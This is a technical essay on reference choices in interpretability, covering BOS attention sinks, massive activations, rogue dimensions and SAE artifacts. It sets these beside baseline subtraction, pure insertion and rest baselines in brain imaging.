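How much BOS contributes can also depend on the text, even though the token is the same in every input. Suppose a head gives BOS 90% of its attention by default and 10% after a trigger word, and that BOS's value vector would add 5 to a later neuron at full attention. BOS then adds 4.5 without the trigger and 0.5 with it. The trigger caused this drop of 4, but RelP treats attention weights as fixed, so the trigger's score includes only what the trigger's own value vector contributes. The drop appears only in BOS's score, so excluding BOS hides it.

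It would therefore be better to check how BOS's score varies before discarding it. A score that is about the same on every prompt carries no information about any particular prompt, but any variation must come from the rest of the text. Arora and colleagues report only BOS's average share in each layer.

The rule "exclude whatever is the same in every prompt" would also remove too much. One of Arora and colleagues' datasets consists of questions about the capital of the state containing a given city. The words before the city are always the same, and so are the model's activations at those words, so the rule would give the word "capital" no credit. Yet one group of neurons gets its input mainly from that word, and when Arora and colleagues set the group to zero on the question about Dallas, the model's top answer changed from "Austin" (96.5% probability) to "Texas" (93.4%). "Capital" explains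 why the model answers with a city rather than a state, which matters when comparing this question with other questions about Dallas. BOS differs from "capital" only in that it also appears in every prompt outside the dataset.

Sok and colleagues, who remove whole heads, similarly note that the BOS token may remain important to the model as a whole even if some of the heads that attend to it are expendable. A low score for the token in one head, or its omission from a list of causes, therefore does not justify deleting it from the input.

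### What attribution graphs leave out

Many researchers now present attributions as graphs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. They replace a model's feed-forward blocks with learned features that are mostly inactive, calculate how much each feature directly affects the others, and keep the features and connections that contribute most to the output.

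*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes one way to calculate these graphs. It holds the attention patterns fixed, which makes the path from one feature to another linear and the direct effects exact. But the graph therefore omits a feature's effect on where heads attend. It could show a head adding a constant from the BOS token, but not which word made the head attend there. It also entirely omits the sink's role as a gate, because a token with a value vector of zero adds nothing, however much attention it draws away from other tokens.

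Kamath and colleagues (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) added a way to decompose the attention computation, which they call a major missing piece of the earlier method. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so the choice of reference matters here too. The BOS token's key is constant. If it serves as its own reference, all the credit for a change in the BOS score goes to the query, and so to the words that shaped the query. But a head can also shift its attention away from BOS because another token's key has become a better match. The BOS score has not changed then, so we can explain why the head switched on only by comparing the two scores.

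## How large constants distort similarity measures and learned features

The learned features in an attribution graph usually come from a second network trained to reproduce a model's activations with minimal squared error. Cosine similarity and variance also depend on squares or products of coordinates, so a coordinate 100 times as large as another can count 10,000 times as much.

Suppose two vectors both have a value of 100 in one coordinate, while their other coordinates form perpendicular vectors of length 10. Their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths, is

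$$\frac{100^2 + 0}{100^2 + 10^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}100} \approx 0.99.$$

Without the shared coordinate, the similarity would be 0. With it, the similarity would be 0.98 even if the remaining parts of the two vectors pointed in opposite directions, so those parts can move the score only between 0.98 and 1.

Centring, which means subtracting the average vector first, solves this if the large value is the same at every token. It works less well for a massive activation, which occurs at only a few tokens. If one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 in some coordinate and the rest have 0, the average is 10, and centring turns the values into 990 and −10. That coordinate still has a variance of 9,900, which is 99% of the total if all the other coordinates have a combined variance of 100.

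### Rogue dimensions

Before massive activations had a name, researchers had found that the vectors of two randomly chosen words were often almost identical by cosine similarity in the late layers of language models. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each coordinate contributed to the average similarity in four models, including BERT and GPT-2. One to five "rogue dimensions" out of 768 dominated the measure. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average similarity between random tokens was 0.981, and a single coordinate contributed 99.6% of it.

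A constant could raise every similarity without changing which pairs of words are most alike. To test whether this was the case, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate and compared the similarities before and after. In XLNet's last layer, the similarities based on the other 767 coordinates explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones, so the top coordinate also largely determined which pairs looked similar.

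Yet zeroing the rogue dimensions in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the predictions. This is consistent with the finding that zeroing massive activations ruins a model, because no attention head comes after the last layer to use them.

The best remedy was standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It brought similarities closer to human judgements of word meaning in all but the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also vary a lot. After standardisation, late layers did about as well as the middle layers, although earlier studies had concluded that late layers represent word meaning poorly.

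### One token can make a whole layer look compressed

A layer's activations on a text form a matrix with one row per token. In the middle layers of many language models, most of the squared norm of this matrix lies along very few directions, a pattern known as a compression valley. The usual measure of this concentration is the entropy of the shares $p_k = \sigma_k^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$, where the $\sigma_k$ are the matrix's singular values. The entropy is low when a few directions account for most of the squared norm.

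Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one massive row is enough to cause this. If $M$ is the squared length of the BOS token's vector and $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, then

$$p_1 \ge \frac{M}{M+R},$$

because the leading direction captures at least as much of the matrix as the BOS vector's own direction does. Take 100 tokens with perpendicular vectors of length 10. Their entropy is 6.64 bits, the highest possible for 100 tokens. Adding a perpendicular BOS vector of length 1,000 raises $p_1$ to 0.99 and cuts the entropy to 0.15 bits, although the other 100 vectors have not changed.

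In Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first feed-forward block adds at the BOS token, so that no massive activation formed. Their normalised entropy measure then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In some other models, the sinks survived even though the entropy rose.

They argue that the middle layers compress information, and point out that simple classifiers trained on a layer's activations work best at 25% to 75% of the model's depth. But their theorem applies to only one row, so a better check is to leave that row out. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured how much of the variance in a middle layer lies along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which the activations vary most.

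| Model | All positions | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no BOS token added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and in Llama with its BOS token, the apparent compression comes almost entirely from the first position. In the other cases, later positions also have large values along PC1, so dropping the first position changes little.

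### What a sparse autoencoder learns from the largest tokens

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions,

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and nearly all the weights $z_j$ are zero for any one token. Each direction with its weight is a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one recognisable concept. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$.

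Suppose a text has 128 tokens, and the first has a vector of length 1,000 while the others have length 10. An SAE that reconstructed the first vector perfectly and returned zero for the rest would account for 98.7% of the total squared size. A 5% error on the first vector would add as much squared error as returning zero for 25 of the others.

The share of variance explained, the usual quality score for SAEs, has the same weakness. If PC1 holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w)$ times the unexplained share of the total. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

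The large component also produces misleading latents. Suppose an SAE has to reconstruct a component of length 100 along PC1. It could use one latent that points in that direction, or two latents that each point 60° away from it on opposite sides. Each of these would add 50 along PC1 and about 87 sideways, and the sideways parts would cancel. Any sideways direction works equally well, so SAEs trained from different random starting points can end up with different pairs. Ablating one latent in a pair leaves a sideways error of about 87, although the original activation had no component in that direction.

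About 1% of the latents in Delisle and Tan's SAEs jointly reconstructed PC1 in this way, and in the most affected models they dominated the ranking of latents by ablation damage. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 latents had no close match in an SAE trained from another starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. In four of the models, removing only the sideways part of each top latent did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent. The ablations therefore mostly measured cancellations that the SAE itself had created.

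### How SAE projects treat the first token

Many projects leave out the troublesome tokens. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, excludes BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from training. It also divides all activations in a layer by one fixed number so that the same training settings suit every layer, but this doesn't change the relative sizes of different tokens' activations. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) instead discards any activation with an extremely large norm, whatever its position. In two of its models, these activations occur mostly at the first token.

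Normalising each token separately keeps every token but gives them all a similar size. *ScopeSAE* (2026) subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and stores both numbers to restore the original scale later. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 use a similar method. Another option is to study the large tokens separately. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) does this for a vision transformer by training one SAE on the 2.37% of patches with the largest norms and others on ordinary patches and registers.

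Delisle and Tan propose a "bypass" in which they subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back before the activation returns to the model. The table compares the bypass with discarding high-norm tokens during training. The loss is the language model's loss when SAE reconstructions replace its activations at every token, and the error is the unexplained variance outside PC1, measured only on ordinary tokens.

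| SAE training | GPT-2: loss | GPT-2: error | Qwen 2.5 7B: loss | Qwen 2.5 7B: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.11 | 13.6% | 2.50 | 27.8% |
| High-norm tokens discarded | 5.32 | 13.4% | 2.87 | 34.3% |
| PC1 bypass | 4.12 | 13.4% | 2.47 | 23.6% |

In GPT-2, discarding the large tokens did no harm on ordinary text positions, but the SAE then reconstructed the large tokens so badly that the model's loss rose by 1.2. Interventions with such an SAE therefore need to leave the excluded tokens' activations unchanged. The bypass avoids this problem. It also made the top latents far more reproducible in the affected models, where the share of the top 50 with a match in another run rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%.

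For an existing SAE, excluding latents aligned with PC1 from the ranking worked nearly as well and also gave better candidates for interventions. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from the top 50 and changed them to try to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". In Pythia 1.4B, this never worked with the original ranking but succeeded 31.9% of the time with the corrected one.

### Latents that are almost always on

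Even SAEs trained without the BOS token have latents that are active on a large share of tokens. These dense latents are hard to interpret, and some researchers have added penalties to SAE training to remove them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) asked whether dense latents are artifacts of training. They counted a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens.

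Researchers trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

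This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the activations, but weaker evidence that the model uses it. Any direction that varies substantially at most tokens could produce dense latents, whether or not later layers read it.

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Since a latent's weight can't be negative, an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Each may be active about half the time, so one or the other is nearly always active. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted the dense latents in Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B into six kinds.

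| Kind | What it tracks | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Early layers for sentences and paragraphs, all layers for texts |
| Context-binding | The current topic within a particular text | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the logits | Last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Last layer |
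| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Early layers |
| Principal-component | PC1 | Throughout the model |

The evidence for position and meaningful-word latents is correlational, but Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also intervened on the context-binding pairs. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Pushing the activations towards one latent in a pair often moved the model's continuation towards the topic that the latent had tracked in that text. When a language model judged the continuations against examples from the same text, it found about 2% to 5% of them unclear for the best pairs. With examples from other texts, it found 53% to 80% unclear. These latents may therefore change meaning with context, although they could also represent something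 general that nobody has identified.

The evidence of a function is strongest for nullspace latents. Removing one from the residual stream lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, meaning the model became more confident. The effect was much smaller when the researchers held the RMS normalisation scaling factor fixed. The likely mechanism is that a large value in a direction that doesn't directly affect the logits makes normalisation shrink the components that do, as a massive activation would. If this halves two logits of 2 and 0, the probability of the more likely token falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The model can therefore lower its confidence through a latent that seems to do nothing when researchers look only at which tokens it promotes.

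More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features, but have no reliable way to tell these from truly dense ones. An SAE can also combine signals that are nearly always present, and it can do so in many equivalent ways, so the dense latents may span the right directions without each latent matching a single direction. The principal-component pair has no clear interpretation, and the classification covers only one model.

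### What normalising and centring can delete

Standardising activations to compare words is fairly safe because it changes only the measurement, not the model. Its main drawback is that a coordinate with tiny, meaningless fluctuations gets as much weight as any other.

Discarding a token's length is riskier. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that ordinary sparse autoencoders use latents unnecessarily to detect length, which RMS normalisation removes before any block reads the activation. They multiplied the cosine between a token's vector and each latent's direction by $\lVert x \rVert^a$, with $a$ learned in training. Setting $a$ to 1 gives the usual score, and setting it to 0 ignores length. When all latents shared one exponent in Qwen3 8B, $a$ settled at about 0.26. Giving each latent its own exponent raised the average accuracy of classifiers that used only the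 best latent from 66.7% to 81.3% over eight tasks, with equally good reconstruction.

On sentiment, however, the standard SAE was 3.5 points better, and the advantage disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use layer normalisation. Naihin and Stambler suggest that vector length may carry a signal in both cases. Length can matter under RMS normalisation too, because it determines how far later layers can turn a token's vector. A vector of length 10 turns by 27° when a perpendicular vector of length 5 is added to it, but a vector of length 1,000 turns by only 0.3°.

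The bypass keeps PC1 for the model but leaves it out of the explanation, so it makes sense only where PC1 dominates. In the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, PC1 accounted for only 11% of the variance, and the bypass lowered the share of top latents that matched across runs from 96% to 92%. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the bypass made the top latents harder for a language model to describe.

The choice of average also matters for centring. Subtracting one average vector from every token leaves the position signals in place. Subtracting a separate average for each position would remove much of the signal in latents that track distance from the start of the text, because that signal is similar in every text. The signal would look like default activity, but the model's computation may depend on it.

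## Baseline subtraction in brain imaging

A living brain is always active, so a single scan of someone performing a mental task can't show which activity belongs to the task. Neuroscientists have faced this problem since they began doing such scans, and they usually solve it by scanning the same person during a control task and subtracting that result from the first. This method, called cognitive subtraction, raises many of the same problems as choosing a reference value for a neural network.

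### What PET and functional MRI measure

Positron emission tomography (PET) tracks a radioactive substance that researchers inject into the bloodstream. Depending on the substance, PET can measure how much blood reaches each part of the brain or how much glucose that part uses.

Functional MRI (fMRI) needs no injection because it relies on haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood. Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen weakens the scanner's signal. In 1986, Fox and Raichle found that stimulation raises blood flow more than it raises oxygen use. The fraction of oxygen that tissue extracted from the blood fell by 19%, according to lecture slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH, 2016). Active tissue therefore contains less deoxygenated haemoglobin, and its blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal rises even though it uses more oxygen.

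The BOLD signal has no natural zero. A teaching slide for AFNI, a program for analysing fMRI data, explains that fMRI can measure only changes between tasks, so every experiment needs a reference task. A simple analysis fits the signal at each point in the brain with

$$y(t) = a + bt + \beta x(t) + \text{noise},$$

where $x(t)$ is 1 during the task and 0 during the reference, after an adjustment for the slow response of the blood supply. The term $bt$ allows for gradual drift, $a$ is the level during the reference task, and $\beta$ is what researchers report as activation. Giving the reference task a coefficient of its own would add nothing. If the signal is 100 during the reference and 102 during the task, then a level of 100 with coefficients of 0 and 2 fits exactly as well as a level of 50 with coefficients of 50 and 52.

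PET can give absolute values, but researchers still need a comparison. In *Task-evoked metabolic demands of the posteromedial default mode network*, 50 people played Tetris while a scanner measured their glucose use in micromoles per 100 grams of tissue per minute. The study still defines activation as a change from a baseline of looking at a crosshair. An absolute value shows how much glucose a region used, but not how much of it went towards playing Tetris.

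### From reaction times to brain maps

The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders introduced the subtraction method in the 1860s to measure how long mental processes take. Suppose a person needs 200 milliseconds to press a key when a light comes on, and 290 milliseconds when they must use the left hand for a red light and the right hand for a green one. The extra 90 milliseconds should be the time needed to tell the colours apart and choose a hand. In a third task, the person presses a single key for red and does nothing for green, so they must tell the colours apart but not choose a hand. If this takes 240 milliseconds, telling the colours apart takes 40 and choosing a hand takes 50.

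Brain imaging researchers apply the same reasoning to maps of activity. An article from Case Western Reserve University gives a typical example. In the main task, people see a noun such as "cake" and say a verb that goes with it, such as "eat". In the control task, they read the noun aloud. Both tasks involve seeing a word and speaking, so subtracting the control map from the main one should leave the activity involved in choosing a verb. Similarly, in *PET Studies of Phonetic Processing of Speech*, Zatorre, Meyer and colleagues subtracted activity during passive listening from activity during tasks in which listeners had to compare the final consonants of words or listen for a particular speech sound.

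Subtraction needs two premises. The control task has to include every process in the main task except the one of interest, and adding that process must leave the others unchanged. The second premise is pure insertion. Let $R(A)$ be a region's activity when a task involves the processes $A$, and let $R(A, B)$ be its activity when the task also involves process $B$. In general,

$$R(A, B) = R(A) + r(B) + I(A, B),$$

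where $r(B)$ is what $B$ contributes in any context, and $I(A, B)$ is whatever depends on the combination. Pure insertion is the premise that $I(A, B)$ is zero. If it is, subtracting $R(A)$ leaves $r(B)$. If it isn't, the map of "process $B$" also contains changes in how the brain carries out $A$.

### Testing pure insertion with a factorial design

Friston and colleagues argued in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) that pure insertion does not hold for how the brain carries out mental processes. They also pointed out that researchers can test it with a factorial design, which varies two processes independently so that each occurs both with and without the other.

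Suppose people see either a meaningless coloured shape or a familiar object. On some trials they say "yes", and on others they name the shape's colour or the object. The numbers below are invented activity levels for a region in the inferotemporal cortex, on the underside of the brain.

| | Say "yes" | Say a name |
|---|---|---|
| See a shape | 10 | 10 |
| See an object | 12 | 18 |

Recognising an object adds 2 when people say "yes", and retrieving a name adds nothing when they see a shape. Under pure insertion, naming an object should therefore give 10 + 2 + 0 = 12. The actual value is 18. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of retrieving a name:

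$$(18 - 12) - (10 - 10) = 6.$$

A researcher who scanned only the two object conditions would conclude that retrieving a name activates this region. One who scanned only the two shape conditions would conclude that it doesn't, even though both used subtraction to isolate the same process.

Friston and colleagues found this pattern in a real experiment. Retrieving an object's name strongly changed the inferotemporal cortex's response to recognising the object, even though retrieving names by itself did not activate the region. They concluded that the region takes part in retrieving names when people name objects, which a simple subtraction could have missed.

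They proposed measuring a process's independent contribution by its main effect, which is its average effect across the other conditions. In the example, the main effect of retrieving a name is 3, the average of 0 and 6. The actual effect is not 3 in either case, so when an interaction is this large, the main effect is a poor guide to what the process does in any particular task.

An interaction can also depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose naming raised the signal from 10 to 15 in one row and from 12 to 18 in the other. The interaction would be 1, the difference between increases of 5 and 6. But both increases are 50%, so the interaction would be zero on a logarithmic scale. Blood flow may not rise in proportion to neural activity, so a small interaction in the signal is weak evidence that two mental processes affect each other. An effect that is absent in one condition and large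 in another, like the one in the table, is much harder to attribute to the measurement scale.

One such experiment is enough to refute pure insertion as a general rule. Subtraction may still work for other tasks or in other regions, where the interaction may be negligible, but researchers can't check whether it is negligible using a design with only two conditions.

### Changing only the baseline

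In 2001, Newman, Twieg and Carpenter tested how much the choice of baseline matters. They had eight participants do a phoneme task, which required attending to the sounds of speech, and compared it with three different baselines. The activation map changed depending on which baseline they used.

The algebra explains why. If $T$ is the activity during the task and $B_1$ and $B_2$ are two baselines, the difference between the two maps is

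$$(T - B_1) - (T - B_2) = B_2 - B_1.$$

Two maps of the same task made with different baselines can differ only because of the baselines. An activation map therefore always describes a pair of conditions, even if its title mentions only one. Such differences are compatible with pure insertion, the assumption that adding one process does not affect the others, because subtracting baselines that involve different processes should leave different maps even if that assumption holds.

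Elin, Malyutina and colleagues (2022) report a more puzzling result in *A New Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Localizer for Preoperative Language Mapping*. They asked 18 Russian speakers to read aloud sentences missing the last word and supply a suitable one. In one baseline, participants read a row of identical syllables and said the syllable once more. In the other, they read a row of made-up words and repeated one of them. Both baselines involve reading and speaking but no real words or grammar.

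Subtracting a baseline of reading made-up words left more extensive activation than subtracting a baseline of reading a repeated syllable, and that activation was more reliable across two scanning sessions. The made-up words should have left less activation, because reading them seems to require everything that reading a repeated syllable does, plus the effort of decoding unfamiliar strings.

There are simpler explanations for this than a failure of pure insertion, though that is also possible. A map shows where a difference passes a statistical threshold, so a baseline with steadier activity can enlarge the map without enlarging the difference. Elin and colleagues also scanned the sentence task separately for each baseline, so $T$ does not cancel exactly. They thought the syllable baseline was more feasible for clinical use, despite its smaller maps.

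### When rest is not zero

The simplest baseline is rest, usually with the person looking at a cross on a screen. *Why should cognitive neuroscientists study the brain's resting state?* explains that subtraction studies have treated rest as a passive null condition for measuring more controlled mental processes. But a person resting in a scanner may daydream, plan dinner or recall the previous task. If these activities use the region under study, the baseline includes activity the researcher is trying to measure.

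Stark and Squire demonstrated the problem in *When Zero Is Not Zero* (2001), a study of the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming new memories. They scanned people at rest, during memory-related tasks and during several simple tasks, such as judging whether a digit is odd or even. The region was substantially more active at rest than during the simple tasks. Using rest as the baseline reduced, eliminated or even reversed the measured effects of memory.

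A constant shift is enough to do all three. In this invented example, the region's activity is 100 during the simple task and 105 at rest.

| Memory condition | Activity | Change from the simple task | Change from rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | +8 | +3 |
| B | 105 | +5 | 0 |
| C | 103 | +3 | −2 |

With rest as the baseline, a researcher would report that the region responds weakly to A, does not respond to B, and is deactivated during C. With the simple task as the baseline, the researcher would report that it responds to all three. The difference between A and C is 5 in both columns, because the baseline cancels when researchers compare two memory conditions directly. The choice of baseline affects only claims about whether a condition activates the region at all.

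Later evidence suggests that medial temporal activity at rest is related to memory. *Medial temporal lobe BOLD activity at rest predicts individual differences* describes scans of 50 young adults who alternated between rest and simple tasks. Those whose medial temporal signal fell most from rest to task did better on memory tests outside the scanner. The relationship held for both tasks, judging numbers and detecting checkerboards, and did not depend on general cognitive ability. Because it is a correlation, it can't show what people were doing at rest or whether that improved their memory.

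The odd-or-even task isn't necessarily the true zero either. A region may be more active at rest because people use it then, or because the simple task suppresses it. Case Western Reserve University reports that Jack and Kubit raised this possibility for subtraction in general, arguing that a region may be more active in the experimental task merely because the control task suppressed it more.

Jack and Kubit's main example was a region near the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes, which many researchers believed redirects attention. Jack and Kubit thought a release from suppression could explain its apparent activation more simply, although Jack acknowledged that they had not disproved the older theory.

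If the simple task suppressed the region's activity by 5, only 3 of the +8 for condition A in the table above would come from anything the memory condition added. The subtraction gives +8 with or without suppression. A simple task is still a better baseline than rest in one respect, because researchers know what they asked people to do and can check whether they did it.

### Choosing a control task for patients

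The choice of baseline matters when surgeons use fMRI to plan operations near the brain's language areas. In 2017, the Organization for Human Brain Mapping set up a working group to standardise these scans. *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping* (Voets, Ashtari and colleagues, 2025) presents the group's recommendations.

One purpose of the scans is to identify the dominant hemisphere for language, since operating on that side carries a greater risk. Voets and colleagues warn that the control condition strongly influences the result. For example, hearing speech activates the auditory areas on both sides of the brain, so tasks in which patients listen to speech are poor at showing which side is dominant unless the control accounts for this.

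A common measure of lateralisation is $(L - R)/(L + R)$, where $L$ and $R$ are the amounts of activation on the left and right. Suppose that understanding speech adds 4 on the left and 1 on the right, while hearing any sound adds 8 on each side. Compared with silence, listening to speech adds 12 on the left and 9 on the right, so the index is 3/21, or 0.14. Subtracting a control task with non-speech sounds leaves 4 and 1, for an index of 3/5, or 0.60. The patient's language processing is the same in both cases, but with silence as the baseline it appears to use both hemispheres almost equally. The shared response to sound hides the difference between the two sides, as the large coordinates that dominate a cosine similarity hide differences in the others.

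For language processing in the temporal lobe, Voets and colleagues suggest control tasks that require a decision about non-linguistic sounds or images. They also advise combining several language tasks, because one person can rely on different hemispheres for different aspects of language. They consider resting-state scans alone insufficient for mapping language when a patient can do a task.

Elin and colleagues give two further reasons to avoid passive baselines. Subtracting rest leaves activity from seeing, speaking and general effort in the map, and nobody can monitor what a resting patient is thinking about. Passive baselines have generally produced less specific and less lateralised maps than active ones, though Elin and colleagues note that some studies found otherwise.

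*A Guide to Designing a Memory fMRI Paradigm for Pre-surgical Evaluation* recommends an active baseline that accounts for attention, language and movement but does not activate the hippocampus. These requirements can conflict, because a baseline task that engages attention and language as much as the memory task does may also lead people to remember some of the material, and so activate the hippocampus.

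### How far the comparison with ablation goes

Cognitive subtraction and ablation are different operations. A scan compares two normal states of a brain without changing any of its parts, whereas ablation changes a part of the network. In the earlier notation, subtracting two conditions $x$ and $x'$ gives

$$(m + d(x)) - (m + d(x')) = d(x) - d(x'),$$

so the constant $m$ cancels, as it does in resample ablation. The closest equivalent in a network is to compare a component's activations on two prompts without replacing either.

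*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares neuroscience with interpretability more directly, though mostly through experiments that silence or destroy brain tissue. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one region disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover from permanent damage to it. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the sudden loss of input, which disrupts downstream circuits. They compare the finch results with self-repair in language models, because in both cases the measured effect depends partly on how the rest of the system responds.

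The birds' immediate difficulty seems more like the damage from zero ablation, which gives later layers input outside their usual range. The birds take time to recover, whereas backup heads in a network respond within the same forward pass, with no weight changes. Permanently removing a component and continuing training would match the recovery more closely.

Hu and colleagues don't mention cognitive subtraction, pure insertion, rest baselines or factorial designs, and the imaging studies above don't mention ablation in artificial networks. No source therefore compares rest with zero ablation, failed pure insertion with self-repair, or factorial designs with joint ablations. These three remaining parallels are analogies based on similar arithmetic, not established results.

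Neither rest nor zero ablation is a neutral baseline, though both are convenient. Stark and Squire's resting baseline contained activity related to memory, so subtracting it removed part of the effect. Zeroing a head can remove a constant that later layers need, which causes damage unrelated to the head's information. Rest is a normal state for the brain, but researchers don't know what activity it contains. In zero ablation they know the replacement value exactly, but the network may never have received it in training. Using the head's mean output instead of zero can address that problem, whereas averaging many minutes of rest would not show what the brain was doing.

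A researcher who interprets a single ablation as a component's contribution assumes that removing the component leaves the other components' contributions unchanged. This assumption resembles pure insertion, and self-repair violates it. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads contribute more when the name movers are ablated, so ablating the name movers alone understates their contribution. In imaging, the equivalent error can go either way, because adding a process may increase or decrease the activity due to others.

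Joint ablations can expose the problem the same way a factorial design does. In the earlier example of a main head and its backup, the four combinations of keeping or ablating each head give these accuracies.

| | Backup present | Backup ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Main head present | 1 | 1 |
| Main head ablated | 1 | 0 |

Ablating the backup head causes no drop when the main head is present and a drop of 1 when the main head is absent, so the interaction is 1. The growth score that Gong and colleagues used to find backup heads has the same form.

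Hu and colleagues describe a similar experiment in mice, though they don't call it factorial. While a mouse waits to make a movement, an area in each hemisphere maintains activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced the area on one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown.

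Whether two ablations interact also depends on the measurement scale. Suppose that two heads each add 3 to the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers, that nothing else contributes, and that neither head responds to the other. Ablating one head leaves a gap of 3 and a correct answer, while ablating both leaves a gap of 0 and accuracy at chance. The ablations interact when measured by accuracy but not when measured by the logit gap. To establish self-repair, researchers therefore have to check that the second head's output changes when they ablate the first.

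Such checks are much easier in networks than in brains, because researchers can repeat a run exactly and ablate any combination of parts. The main obstacle is the number of combinations. The 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B form 523,776 pairs, and testing only pairs would miss a function that three heads can each perform alone. Gong and colleagues avoided most of this work by first removing a set of heads that earlier research had identified, which is possible only when researchers already have candidate heads.

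## The dispute over the brain's resting state

In the 1990s, brain imaging researchers kept finding regions where activity fell during a task. If pure insertion holds, subtracting a control scan should reveal only increases. A decrease is easy to explain when the control condition is itself a task, because the control task may involve something that the main task doesn't. But the decreases also appeared when people in the control condition only looked at a cross or lay still with their eyes closed.

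The decreases in activity occurred in much the same places whatever the task. In 1997, Shulman and colleagues combined data from nine PET studies, which had 132 participants in total. The participants processed an image in one condition and just looked at it in the other. During the tasks, activity fell in the posterior cingulate cortex and the neighbouring precuneus, on the inner surface of the brain towards the back. It also fell in the medial prefrontal cortex at the front and in parts of the parietal lobes at the sides. Researchers now call these regions the default mode network.

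Raichle and Snyder (2007), in *A default mode of brain function*, recall failing to publish a paper in 1998 because of how they had described decreases in activity during tasks. A referee objected that these might be "actual activations in the so-called resting state". Subtraction can't settle this, because the difference between task and rest is the same whether the task lowered a region's activity or rest raised it.

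### A baseline defined by oxygen

To answer the referee, they needed to tell whether a region was activated at rest without comparing rest with another condition. In an earlier article with the same main title, Raichle, MacLeod and colleagues (2001) proposed using the oxygen extraction fraction (OEF), the share of the oxygen in arriving blood that the tissue uses:

$$\text{OEF} = \frac{\text{oxygen use}}{\text{blood flow} \times \text{oxygen content of arterial blood}}.$$

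A brief rise in brain activity increases blood flow more than oxygen use, so it lowers the oxygen extraction fraction (OEF). For example, if flow rises by 10% and oxygen use by 5%, an OEF of 0.40 falls to 0.38. PET can measure the OEF in absolute terms during a single condition.

At rest, blood flow differs almost fourfold between the brain's grey and white matter. Oxygen use varies along with it, so the oxygen extraction fraction (OEF), the share of delivered oxygen that tissue uses, is nearly the same everywhere. Raichle and colleagues took this as a sign that each region's blood supply had reached a balance with its long-term level of activity, and defined the brain's mean OEF as the baseline. A region with a lower OEF is activated, and one with a higher OEF is deactivated. A region can therefore be very active at rest without counting as activated, because its OEF can still be at the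 baseline.

Raichle and colleagues measured the oxygen extraction fraction (OEF) in 13 regions where tasks reduce activity, in two groups of 19 people resting with their eyes closed. Around the posterior cingulate, blood flow was 37% above the brain's average in one group and 28% above it in the other, but the OEF was only 1.0% and 3.5% above average. None of the 13 regions differed significantly from the mean. A search of the whole brain found no activated areas, though parts of the visual cortex had a raised OEF, probably because people had their eyes closed. The researchers concluded that tasks lower activity in these regions from a true baseline. They suggested that the brain has a default mode of functioning, which it suspends during demanding tasks.

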